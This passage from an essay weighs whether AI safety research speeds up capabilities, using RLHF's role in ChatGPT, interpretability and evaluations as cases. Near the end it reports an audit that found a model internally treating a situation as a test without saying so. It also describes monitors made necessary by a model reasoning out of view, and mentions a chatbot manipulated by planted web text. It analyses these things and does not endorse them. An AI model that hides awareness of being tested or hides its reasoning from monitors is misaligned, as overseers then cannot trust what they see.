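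The verdict can also depend on how the evaluator divides time into periods. Suppose the later period in case 1 is split in two. The grant is worth +2 to +4 in the second decade, when the method prevents some accidents, and −7 to +5 after that, which adds up to the same −5 to +9 as before. The first decade is then determinately worse and the second determinately better. Because the two together range from −1 to +3, they become separate maximal bracket-sets that disagree, and the rule no longer ranks the options. Kollin and colleagues ask for a "sufficiently fine" division but don't specify how fine it must be.

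Bracketing by time is more attractive when the near-term effect is what someone cares about. DiGiovanni imagines making decisions only for himself and the people he loves, with units of time within their lives as the locations. The verdict in favour of sparing one of them some pointless pain in the near future feels weighty to him, even though he is probably clueless about the effect on their lives as a whole. He is less sure about the theory in general, and doubts that a verdict from bracketing deserves as much weight as the same verdict from expected value. A safety funder has more reason for doubt, because the grant was not made for the sake of its near-term effect.

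### Setting aside reasons or pathways

Perhaps bracketing should set aside effects rather than beneficiaries. In one critic's example, an act gives someone a tasty snack now but leaves broken glass in the ground, where it will very probably resurface in a century and injure a passer-by. The act also raises or lowers the chance of a dictatorship lasting thousands of years, and nobody can judge which. The passer-by might live under that dictatorship, so the act's overall effect on them is indeterminate. The rule therefore sets them aside, along with their near-certain injury, and recommends the act. The critic would instead sort effects by how imprecise their probabilities are, regardless of whom they affect, and so would ignore the dictatorship and count the injury.

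Clifton (2025) sketched a view of this kind in *Reasons-based choice and cluelessness*, several months before he and his co-authors published the bracketing paper. He treats a decision as a weighing of reasons, giving each reason a weight and summing the weights for each option. For the malaria nets, he puts the reasons from direct effects in one group and those from knock-on effects, such as population growth, in another. The knock-on reasons point in different directions and nobody has a principled way to weigh them, so he suggests giving the whole group a weight of zero.

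For the example grant, the first group would contain the 0.02 points of direct risk reduction and the second would contain the spillover, which runs from −0.008 to +0.08. Setting the second group to zero leaves only the direct effect, so the funder approves the grant, as direct-effect evaluation requires. The view also explains why one more argument about acceleration shouldn't change the decision. Clifton has no estimate for the second group, so he can keep it at zero after learning something new. If he claimed instead that the knock-on effects cancel exactly, any new consideration would move their total away from zero. He says he isn't fully convinced, and admits that the boundary between reasons he can weigh and reasons he can't will often be unclear.

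That boundary is a problem for AI safety in particular. Clifton sorts reasons by how well principles he accepts support their weights, and one of his examples of a poorly supported belief is that misaligned AI will kill everyone. If pressed for a probability, he might say 10% to 90%, but he thinks a shrug would be more honest. The grant's direct effect depends on this probability. If the alignment method removes one part in 2,500 of the risk, the grant is worth 0.02 percentage points when the risk is 50%, and anywhere from 0.004 to 0.036 across Clifton's range. The evaluator still knows the direction of the effect, assuming the research doesn't backfire, and perhaps that is enough to keep it as a reason even though its size is vague.

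If it is, the evaluator has to treat acceleration in the same way. Suppose every committee member thinks faster AI is harmful or at best neutral, so the spillover runs from 0 to +0.08 points. Its direction is then as clear as that of the direct effect, and the evaluator can't set it aside. If we apply the maximal-set rule to pathways instead of people, the direct effect and the spillover form two sets that favor opposite choices, so the rule gives no ranking. The pathway version approves the grant only if at least one committee member thinks faster AI might reduce the risk. That is a strange condition for direct-effect evaluation, since most people who leave out acceleration presumably do so without thinking it might be good.

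The answer also changes with how the evaluator divides the pathways. Suppose that press coverage of the result adds a race effect of 0.001 points. Suppose also that each week of acceleration adds between 0.002 and 0.022 points of risk through lost research time and removes between 0.002 and 0.004 through political reaction, which gives the usual net range of −0.002 to +0.02. All three divisions in the table use these beliefs and assume four weeks of acceleration. Negative numbers again mean lower risk.

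| Pathways | Maximal sets | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment; acceleration; press | Alignment and press (−0.019) | Fund |
| Alignment; lost research time; political reaction; press | Alignment, political reaction and press (−0.035 to −0.027); lost research time and press (+0.009 to +0.089) | No ranking |
| Adoption of the method by companies; press | Press (+0.001) | Reject |

The last division is as natural as the others. A company's decision to adopt the method is a single event that makes its models both safer and more profitable, so an evaluator might well list it once. Because its overall effect is indeterminate, the evaluator sets it aside, and the result then depends only on the press coverage.

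Kollin and colleagues mention that someone could bracket possible states of the world instead, but this has the same difficulty. One evaluator could separate out the states in which the grant brings AI forward by less than a week. The grant lowers the risk in all of these, and its effect across the remaining states is indeterminate, so under the rule the evaluator approves the grant. Another evaluator could separate out the states in which the grant brings AI forward by at least two weeks and each week adds at least 0.012 points of risk. The grant raises the risk in all of these, and its effect across the remaining states is again indeterminate, so under the same rule this evaluator rejects the grant.

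DiGiovanni had made this objection before the paper appeared. Impartial Partially quotes him as saying that a donor could claim that nets clearly save lives and that their other effects are unclear. The donor could equally claim that nets clearly make some enormous, happy future less likely, perhaps by raising extinction risk, and that the *other* effects are unclear. Without an argument for preferring one way of dividing the effects, bracketing gives the donor little guidance.

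Impartial Partially argues that effects should be divided by person, because an evaluator should judge all the direct and indirect effects on a person together. The essay, which took joint second place in a competition that Clifton and DiGiovanni helped judge (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*), is persuasive on this point. But it avoids arbitrary divisions by refusing to split the effects on a single person, and the safety evaluator needs to split them.

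An evaluator could instead divide effects by purpose, keeping those that the work was meant to have. This at least gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on whose purpose counts. If a company paid for identical research to sell more subscriptions, the acceleration would be the intended effect and the safety benefit a side effect, even though the nurse's chance of dying would be the same.

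### Spillovers that grow with success

Even with an agreed list of pathways, it is doubtful that every spillover belongs on it as a separate item. The example grant prevents a catastrophe only if companies use the method, and using it is also what makes their products better. Let s be the share of the industry that adopts the method, and suppose that full adoption brings AI forward by four weeks. Then:

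change in catastrophe probability = s × (−0.02 + 4h)

Here h is still the risk that each week of acceleration adds. The share s affects the size of the change in risk but not its sign, which depends only on whether h is above 0.005 points. Suppose h is 0.01. A method that every company adopts then raises the risk by 0.02 points overall, and one that half of them adopt raises it by 0.01. An evaluator who looks only at direct effects would wrongly prefer the first method, because it directly removes twice as much risk.

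A defender of the pathway version can reply that two effects may share a cause even if only one of them can be assessed. The evaluator might know fairly well how much safer the method makes a model but have no idea what a week of acceleration does, and learning more about adoption wouldn't help them find out. This reply reasonably separates what the evaluator can know about each effect, but an evaluator who counts adoption in the grant's favour still has to explain why the same adoption can't count against it.

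Some spillovers are separate from the direct benefit. A safety team might write efficient training software that other researchers use even if the safety method fails. Risk compensation occurs when developers take more risks because a safety measure makes each step seem safer. It depends on whether the method appears to work, so it can occur without any direct benefit. An evaluator can list these effects separately without counting one event twice. They are also easier to prevent. For example, the team could keep the software private without making the safety method less useful.

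### Direct effects without the principle

The other two defences of direct-effect evaluation don't depend on bracketing. One is the empirical judgement that the spillover is small. If acceleration is at most half a week, as in the earlier example, every committee member agrees that the grant helps the nurse and everyone else at risk. The bracket-set then includes all these people again, and ordinary expected value gives the same answer. Christiano's argument from shares makes this judgement plausible for a typical safety project.

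The other defence is the working rule of ignoring acceleration when reviewers' estimates of it are too noisy to help. A funder should be willing to abandon this rule for any kind of project where it works badly.

An evaluator whose claim of a small spillover is challenged can no longer fall back on saying that spillovers are impossible to assess. On the published theory, that answer also removes the catastrophe reduction from the case for the grant. This matters most for a training method that every large company might adopt, because half a week is then not obviously a safe upper limit, and a rule that works well for ordinary projects may be a poor guide here.

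## RLHF and the commercial success of chatbots

RLHF is the best-known safety method that the whole AI industry adopted. Safety researchers developed it so that people could teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. In the earlier workforce illustration, a decade of work by the entire safety field brought AI forward by 2.6 weeks. People who know the history well disagree about whether RLHF alone brought it forward by more than that.

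### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict text from the internet. At this stage it contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use, because it continues a text instead of doing what someone asks. For example, it may follow a question with more questions, as a web page might.

Developers usually start to fix this with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to many prompts and the model learns to imitate them. The developers then have the model write several answers to the same prompt and ask people to rank them. They use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. The scores predict people's choices:

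probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Chess ratings predict the winner in much the same way. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, so the method is affordable. But the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model trained against it for long enough will find answers that score well and that people would dislike. Developers therefore subtract a penalty when the model drifts from its supervised version:

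adjusted reward = r − β × ln(new probability of the answer / old probability)

The number β sets how strict the penalty is. If β is 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses 0.23 points.

Supervised fine-tuning needs people who can write a good answer, while the ranking stage only needs people who can recognise one. This difference matters for safety because future AI systems may do useful things that no human could demonstrate, but it is less clear how much it mattered for chatbots.

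### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Christiano, Leike and colleagues first applied the method to Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and took three to five seconds to pick the better one. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, and it is unclear how anyone would write a reward for that by hand. The researchers cited concerns about misaligned AI as part of their motivation. They also wrote that learning hard-to-specify goals would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL", so the possibility of a capabilities spillover was visible from the start.

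OpenAI's safety team then moved to language. Christiano's first prototype, in mid-2017, did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving built a larger team, which finished its first language project in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano led the group until early 2021. By then a follow-up project had made the method look ready for production, and some of the team had started applying it to OpenAI's products.

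InstructGPT is a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. They used roughly 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. For each reward model prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons for training the reward model.

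Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The test used requests like those OpenAI's customers submitted, and GPT-3 often failed to attempt the task as asked, so contractors could prefer the small model's answers even if it didn't know more. The result doesn't show how much reinforcement learning added, because InstructGPT also went through supervised fine-tuning.

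Some of the improvements plausibly helped safety. InstructGPT made up facts in 21% of tasks where it should have used only the supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But during training the team prioritized helpfulness to the user, and the model usually followed harmful instructions too. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3.

RLHF had obvious commercial value. Training the largest model with it took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3 (60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640). Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. An early commentary, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, recommended the work even to people who cared only about capabilities.

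In its announcement of ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) said that it had used InstructGPT's methods with slightly different data. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and then ranked the model's replies. The underlying model came from the newer GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI released ChatGPT for free on 30 November 2022. A year later, Orosz (2023) wrote in *Inside OpenAI* that OpenAI might be the hottest company in tech.

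### Why Christiano worked on it

Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) defends early RLHF work mainly as a step towards harder problems. He has long thought that the simplest plausible way to align AI is to have people, perhaps with AI help, rate a system's actions by their expected consequences, and to train the system to take the actions they rate highly. He also expects simple versions of this to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well until it is powerful enough to do serious damage.

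Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to were not interested in those difficulties, because they thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical anyway. He wanted to remove that objection. More ambitious proposals, such as having two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also need a model that can learn from such judgements. With working RLHF, researchers could build these proposals and study how RLHF fails, instead of arguing about both in the abstract. Safety researchers would also gain engineering experience, which he thinks they would lack if they avoided every problem whose solution makes AI more useful.

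Some critics reply that RLHF hides problems by training a model to look well behaved. If so, the direct effect is smaller than Christiano believes, or negative, regardless of spillover. He answers that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that if RLHF were unavailable, developers would try many cruder fixes before looking for a deep one. He accepts that if learning from human evaluations cannot work at all, most of the benefits he lists are not real.

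### What ChatGPT's release did to AI investment

Oliver Habryka, then a Long-Term Future Fund manager, challenged this defence soon after ChatGPT's success. He argued that RLHF had removed a commercial bottleneck, because it was nearly the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. In his view, ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

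Christiano thought this was far too much. He attributed ChatGPT's impact to a large gap between what the public believed language models could do and what they could already do. He argued that something, probably the release of GPT-4, would soon have closed that gap. He also pointed out that the models themselves had improved a lot between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

Habryka then explained his figure. He guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, that it could vary by about 50% from year to year, and that around half of that variation depended on which products succeeded. On those guesses, $50–125 billion depended on product success, and his figure required attributing 8% to 20% of that to ChatGPT. That share seemed reasonable to him for the most successful AI product so far.

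Much of the disagreement was about what counts as AI investment. Christiano was willing to accept $10 billion out of $200–500 billion, an increase of 2–5%. Another participant argued that the total was too high. If each of four big companies spent $50 billion, and each new employee cost $900,000 including equipment, each company would have to hire about 55,000 people in a year. With a total of $100 billion, the same method would attribute only $25 billion to products, and ChatGPT would have to account for 40% of that. Habryka had said that even 40% wouldn't seem totally crazy.

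Christiano and Habryka agreed about the added investment but not about how much it would accelerate AI. Christiano guessed that a 2–5% increase in total investment would bring powerful AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than one week if the increase lasted only a year. He estimated the overall effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16. Habryka expected the new money to go more directly into building highly general AI, and guessed that this made it three to five times as harmful as other AI investment. Applying that multiplier to Christiano's one to two weeks gives 3 to 10 weeks. The rest of Habryka's estimate must come from his other considerations, chiefly a small chance that ChatGPT made an enormous difference to competition. He worried even more about bringing Microsoft and Google into a race than about the lost time.

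These estimates are for the release of ChatGPT, not for RLHF. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano gave no percentage but thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, so the table uses an illustrative 10% for him.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration from releasing ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's impact | 10% (illustrative) | At least 50% |
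| Acceleration from RLHF, if nobody else would have developed it | 0.1–0.4 weeks | At least 4–8 weeks |

Christiano's figures put RLHF's effect at a few days at most, which fits his guess about his own influence at OpenAI. The effect of this one method is larger than that of a decade of spillovers in the workforce illustration if Habryka's figures are used instead.

GPT-4's release date gives a rough check on the first row. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If Christiano is right that it would have prompted investors and competitors to react anyway, then ChatGPT moved their reaction forward by about 15 weeks. His estimate implies that this sped up AI progress by 7% to 27% of that time, while Habryka's implies 53% to 107%. Habryka's figures are hard to believe if ChatGPT changed only the date of the reaction, because companies were already training better models during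 those weeks and would have continued. They are more plausible if the surprise permanently changed how hard companies competed. Habryka's estimate therefore depends heavily on a race effect that is harder to check than the investment figures.

The assumption about GPT-4 could also be wrong. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led ChatGPT's development, told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that GPT-4 had finished training before ChatGPT came out, and that nobody at the company was very excited about the weaker chatbot. Some of the team wanted to wait and launch with GPT-4, according to Techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024). That supports Christiano's view that a delay would have been short. But the team also saw chatbots as a minor area and considered building a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding. If OpenAI had released GPT-4 only as a tool like that, the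 public might have taken longer to notice.

### How much of ChatGPT's appeal came from RLHF

OpenAI had released two similar models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, that seem to offer a direct test. Both came from the GPT-3.5 series, and *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) identifies RLHF as the addition that produced text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between the two.

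The results depend on the task. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* tested both models on classifying 250 restaurant and shop reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, 002 got 91.6% right and 003 got 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews that could easily be chance. Without examples, 003's accuracy was more than 30% higher. It was also much better at writing poems that rhymed, though its summaries were about 65% longer. Scale had supplied OpenAI with human feedback for 003, so it wasn't a neutral judge, but the pattern makes sense. RLHF made little difference to experts who knew how to write a prompt but helped people who just typed a request, as most of ChatGPT's new users did, a great deal.

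InstructGPT's results also suggest a larger effect than Christiano's description does. Contractors preferred the RLHF model to the supervised baseline about 73% of the time, even though the baseline had learned from the same team's demonstrations. That is a considerable advantage for a product, though preferences in a test don't translate directly into sales.

A further problem with using 002 as the version without RLHF is that it had also learned from human feedback. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* explains that OpenAI trained it on human-written answers and on model-written answers that people had rated seven out of seven. It lacked only the reinforcement learning, and participants in the 2023 discussion disagreed about whether to call this training procedure RLHF. The comparison can therefore show what a reward model and reinforcement learning add once a company is already collecting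 ratings, but not what would have happened if nobody had thought of training on people's ratings.

Schulman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that he thought an outsider with access to GPT-3.5 could have made something "decently close" to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning. One round of training on human-written answers wouldn't have been enough, because a model struggles to imitate text it would not naturally produce. The outsider would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own outputs, which Schulman called non-trivial. This is good evidence that ChatGPT was possible without RLHF, but it also suggests that the substitute would have taken extra time and would have worked partly because it resembled RLHF.

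The interface clearly mattered too. Schulman told Manke that ChatGPT probably caught on because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality, though he said it also made things up slightly less often. Some participants in the 2023 discussion thought the free chat window explained most of the excitement, since GPT-3.5 models had been available for months without causing it. But that evidence applies only to 002, because OpenAI released 003 two days before ChatGPT. One participant had run small Turing tests on 002 and found its dialogue unimpressive, then noticed a clear improvement on ChatGPT's first day.

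The chat format may also have improved the training. Schulman said that people have an intuitive idea of how a helpful assistant should behave in conversation, whereas "complete this text helpfully" confused both the model and the people labelling its answers. Some of the quality that users noticed therefore came from the decision to build a chatbot rather than from RLHF alone.

Habryka's favourite evidence was Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Sydney became notorious for hostile and erratic replies. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had used supervised training instead of RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, ChatGPT without RLHF would have been like Sydney, which was not a viable product. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training alone, it would still fail far worse than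 ChatGPT.

Sydney is weak evidence, partly because Gwern was guessing. It also repeated itself in ways that 002 and Google's chatbot LaMDA did not. Neither of those models had been through reinforcement learning, which suggests that Sydney's repetition came from bad training by Microsoft. Sydney also read web pages, so users could manipulate it by planting text online. A strong model could evidently misbehave with or without RLHF, since Schulman recalled that OpenAI's first instruction-following versions of GPT-4, which used the company's existing reinforcement learning methods, also sometimes gave "pretty unhinged outputs".

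But Habryka's more general point holds despite these objections. A large company deciding whether to launch a chatbot cares about the chatbot's worst answers as well as its average ones, because a few offensive replies can make the news. Tests of average accuracy, such as Scale's, don't measure how bad the worst answers are. One participant guessed that RLHF helps modestly with producing good answers and considerably more with avoiding bad ones. If that is right, RLHF may have contributed more to ChatGPT's success than the comparison between 002 and 003 suggests.

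On this evidence, Habryka's estimate of "at least half" looks somewhat high, because the interface, the stronger base model and the dialogue data also contributed. Christiano's claim that supervised training would have a "very similar" effect looks somewhat optimistic, unless that training includes the repeated rounds of human correction that Schulman described.

### Whether someone else would have developed it

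The inventors of a method can have little effect on when a product is released, even if the product depends on that method. Christiano was confident that somebody would have used RLHF once language models were good enough to sell. He pointed to Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. Christiano thought Schulman would have built RLHF "or something else equally good".

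Other groups were also training models to follow instructions. In 2021 researchers released FLAN and T0, collections of standard language tasks rewritten as instructions. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on these collections, contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. The supervised baseline also beat both, so a large part of InstructGPT's advantage came from better data. Classification and question answering, which are easy to score automatically, made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted. Any company with its own customers could have discovered that. So others would have developed the general idea without the safety team, though perhaps in a less polished form.

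Habryka replied that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up RLHF between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He put the interval at a year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half, which makes his argument stronger. DeepMind was also using RLHF by early 2023, but Irving had moved there from OpenAI, so it isn't an independent case either. Habryka also thought Schulman was partly motivated by safety and might have been talked out of the work. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

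Schulman's own account gives each of them some support. He told Manke that the safety team had already applied RLHF to summarisation when he decided to "jump on the bandwagon", around the time GPT-3 finished training. GPT-3's success drew him to language models, as Christiano said, but he then took up a method the safety team had spent three years developing. Valuable ideas can also go unused for a long time. TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a summary of a later interview, quotes him as saying that with full hindsight a few people could have reached GPT-3.5's level in 2018 or 2019.

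Habryka also recalled earlier conversations in which defenders of RLHF research had argued instead that if RLHF really were a commercial bottleneck, capabilities researchers would already be working on it. He admitted he might be misremembering Christiano's part in this. But the argument clearly failed as a prediction, and a funder should be wary of it in other cases, because the lack of commercial interest in 2018 was a poor guide to commercial value in 2022.

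Christiano has a reasonable answer to the objection that replaceability reduces the benefits of RLHF research as much as its harms. The team worked on RLHF before it had much commercial value, and others would have developed it once it did. In the meantime, safety researchers could use it to start on harder problems. Starting early could therefore bring several extra years of safety research but only a few extra weeks of commercial progress.

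He then conceded that those early years were worth less than he had hoped. Most of the follow-up research did not work well even on models as large as GPT-3 and seemed to start working only later. He had expected debate and similar techniques to give interesting results on one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but he was off by about two orders of magnitude in scale. He called this the most compelling argument against the work's impact, since the team could have studied approaches suited to small models while waiting for others to develop RLHF. The concession weakens the benefit side of his asymmetry, regardless of how much the work accelerated AI development.

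Christiano also thought that critics were wrong to focus on RLHF. He said the strongest case for negative impact was that safety-motivated people had helped to train language models in the first place.

An intermediate estimate shows how much is at stake. Suppose that RLHF accounted for 30% of ChatGPT's impact, and that the safety team's head start was responsible for half of that. Using the full range of 1 to 16 weeks for the release, the acceleration is:

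lowest: 1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 weeks

highest: 16 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 2.4 weeks

The two fractions are guesses, but they fit the evidence better than zero or one would. At the low end, RLHF caused about a day of acceleration, which is easily consistent with Christiano's general view. At the high end, it caused nearly as much acceleration as the whole safety field does in a decade in the workforce illustration, so half a week is not a safe upper limit for a method this widely used.

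### What later training methods suggest

Developers have since found that they can do without much of the original machinery. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists several simpler methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO makes use of a mathematical property of the penalised reward. The best possible model under that reward makes each answer's new probability proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). The difference between two answers' scores is therefore:

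r(A) − r(B) = β × [ln(new/old probability of A) − ln(new/old probability of B)]

Developers can substitute the right-hand side into the formula for human preferences and train the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Another method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, uses a label marking each answer as desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need comparisons between answers.

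This fits Christiano's prediction that cruder or simpler alternatives might work just as well. But DPO appeared six years after the 2017 paper, and its inventors derived it from the reward that RLHF already used. It still depends on people's judgements of a model's answers. Its success shows that reinforcement learning was unnecessary by 2023, but not whether anyone would have had a good substitute in 2022 if nobody had worked on RLHF.

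Another limitation of RLHF was apparent from the beginning. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it noted that the training had no source of truth and that trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. A reward model learns what people approve of, which sometimes includes mistakes. In mathematics and programming, developers can avoid this problem by rewarding a model when its final answer is correct or its code passes tests.

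Reinforcement learning on such checkable tasks became central after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. The researcher Ross Taylor said in an Interconnects interview that open research had focused far too much on mathematics and code. Companies also apply the approach to longer tasks. In a Latent Space interview, Ashvin Nair, who moved from OpenAI to the coding company Cursor, describes the aim of training models on the whole process of writing code, checking logs and fixing errors.

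Human preferences still matter where no test can check the answer, such as for tone, helpfulness and deciding which requests to refuse. Even there, Interconnects reports growing interest in rubrics as an alternative to reward models. With rubrics, a language model judges each answer against criteria written for that prompt. Interconnects also mentions a report that OpenAI was scaling up this approach. RLHF in its original form is thus one part of a longer training process for the models of 2025 and 2026, and probably not the part that contributes most to their ability to reason or write software.

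This makes RLHF look less important to long-run AI progress than it did in early 2023. However, the safety team also built infrastructure for training language models with reinforcement learning, which may have helped OpenAI when it began working on reasoning models. If so, neither Christiano nor Habryka counted this spillover, because both were estimating the effects of a chatbot. The contribution may have been small, since reinforcement learning was already one of OpenAI's main interests and Schulman led a team devoted to it.

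Christiano expects improvements to RLHF to keep making AI more useful, and he wants each project to show that it addresses an important failure. He favours work on rare but very harmful errors, on questions where human judges can't easily tell whether an answer is right, and on cases where a model seems to have information that its answers leave out. A project that only made preference training cheaper would be much less likely to meet that standard, even if it was labelled alignment research.

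## Spillovers from interpretability, evaluations and process supervision

RLHF is the standard example of safety work that advanced capabilities. People cite it because it was so successful, so it is a poor guide to safety research in general. Interpretability, safety evaluations and process supervision could each advance capabilities in a different way, but for most of them there is less evidence than for RLHF.

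### Interpretability and new architectures

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, and their findings could help engineers find its faults or design a better one. Christiano thinks the spillovers are often well above zero, especially when the research really helps explain what a model is doing. An opponent in the same discussion replied that they couldn't name any state-of-the-art model that had become more accurate because of interpretability.

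Christiano and his opponent were partly counting different things. Christiano included anything that makes AI products more valuable, and unreliability keeps many products off the market. His opponent counted only general abilities, such as classification accuracy, and thought making AI easier to sell had a very small effect compared with working on capabilities directly.

The best documented case under the narrower definition is H3, a language model design that Fu, Dao and colleagues presented in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each word with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a text therefore roughly quadruples the computation attention requires. State space models keep a running summary instead, so the computation they require grows only a little faster than the text, but they were worse than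 transformers at language.

To find out why, Fu and colleagues used a small test based on interpretability research at Anthropic, which had identified "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came next. In the test, a model reads 30 symbols and has to recall the one that followed a special marker. Attention got 100% right, while two existing state space models got 36% and 7%, where guessing would get 5%. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models couldn't reliably remember what followed an event or compare distant parts of a text. They designed H3 to do both, and it also scored 100% on the test.

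The improvement carried over to real text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. A transformer scored 20.6, H3 scored 21.0, and the better of the two older models scored 24.0. H3 closed 3.0 of the 3.4 points between that older model and the transformer. A hybrid that kept two attention layers scored 19.6, better than the transformer.

Interpretability clearly influenced H3, but the design might have appeared without it. Fu and colleagues also drew on linear attention, a variant of attention that needs less computation, and used a second recall test that they credit to a different paper. The older models scored 86% and 78% on that test, against 100% for attention, so it would have revealed the same weakness, though less clearly.

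H3's effect on AI progress is harder to judge. In 2023 one researcher who had followed such cases knew of none that had contributed to a state-of-the-art model, and pointed out that few clever designs survive once developers train much larger models. Mamba, an architecture released later that year, drew on H3's design, and companies such as AI21 Labs and Nvidia have combined Mamba with attention in released models. The claim that interpretability has almost no record of spillovers therefore looks weaker now. Frontier AI companies mostly keep their architectures secret, so outsiders can't check whether their best models use anything similar.

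The size of the spillovers also depends on what counts as interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* includes the field-wide study of how attention behaves, which it credits with "numerous fundamental improvements". By that definition the spillovers are substantial, but much of the work is ordinary machine learning research that no safety funder paid for.

Capabilities work can also make models easier to interpret. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revisits an image model whose last layer had almost no neurons that researchers could interpret. After engineers later changed the architecture to help deep layers learn, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Someone who saw only that better models were also more interpretable might wrongly credit interpretability research for the improvement.

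Some critics think the danger comes mainly from exploratory research, which tries to understand networks in general. They argue that general knowledge should help capabilities more than alignment, because more people work on capabilities and the problems are easier. They prefer research aimed at a model's values. One reply is that if capabilities researchers already have many ways to make progress, one more may add little, while a single workable idea could matter a great deal to alignment. Neither side has much data. The critics concede that interpretability has produced few lasting capability gains, but they add that it has produced just as few alignment gains.

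### Interpretability in audits and production

Large interpretability teams have since moved towards narrower problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes such a change at Google DeepMind. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes one at Anthropic, where the team now favours research likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months.

One of Anthropic's newer tools translates a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe the activity and another to reconstruct it from the description, rewarding the pair when the reconstruction was accurate. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation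 as a test but its output didn't mention this.

According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this kind. Capabilities progress created the need for them. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what it writes reveals less.

A company with a monitor might release an agent that it would otherwise consider too risky, even if the monitor doesn't make the model any more capable. It could then spend the revenue on further research. Christiano's broader definition includes this effect, unlike his opponent's. Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so they probably don't justify many releases on their own.

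### How a safety test becomes a target

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, such as carry out a cyberattack. A good one needs hard, realistic tasks and a reliable way to score attempts, ideally by computer. A developer trying to make a model better at computer security needs the same things, because reinforcement learning can reward a model for anything a computer can score. A developer who doesn't train on the tasks may still use the published scores to choose between training methods.

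The best documented change of role is that of GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. It was created for oversight research, not as a danger test, to study how experts could get truthful answers from AI systems that know more than they do. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead uses GPQA, along with the general knowledge test MMLU, to measure models' knowledge, and also lists GPQA scores that developers published themselves.

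GPQA evidently became a standard measure of capability. It is much less clear whether it sped up progress, since developers already had MMLU and could have written their own difficult science questions. Its effect on timelines is at most that of having a better measure somewhat earlier.

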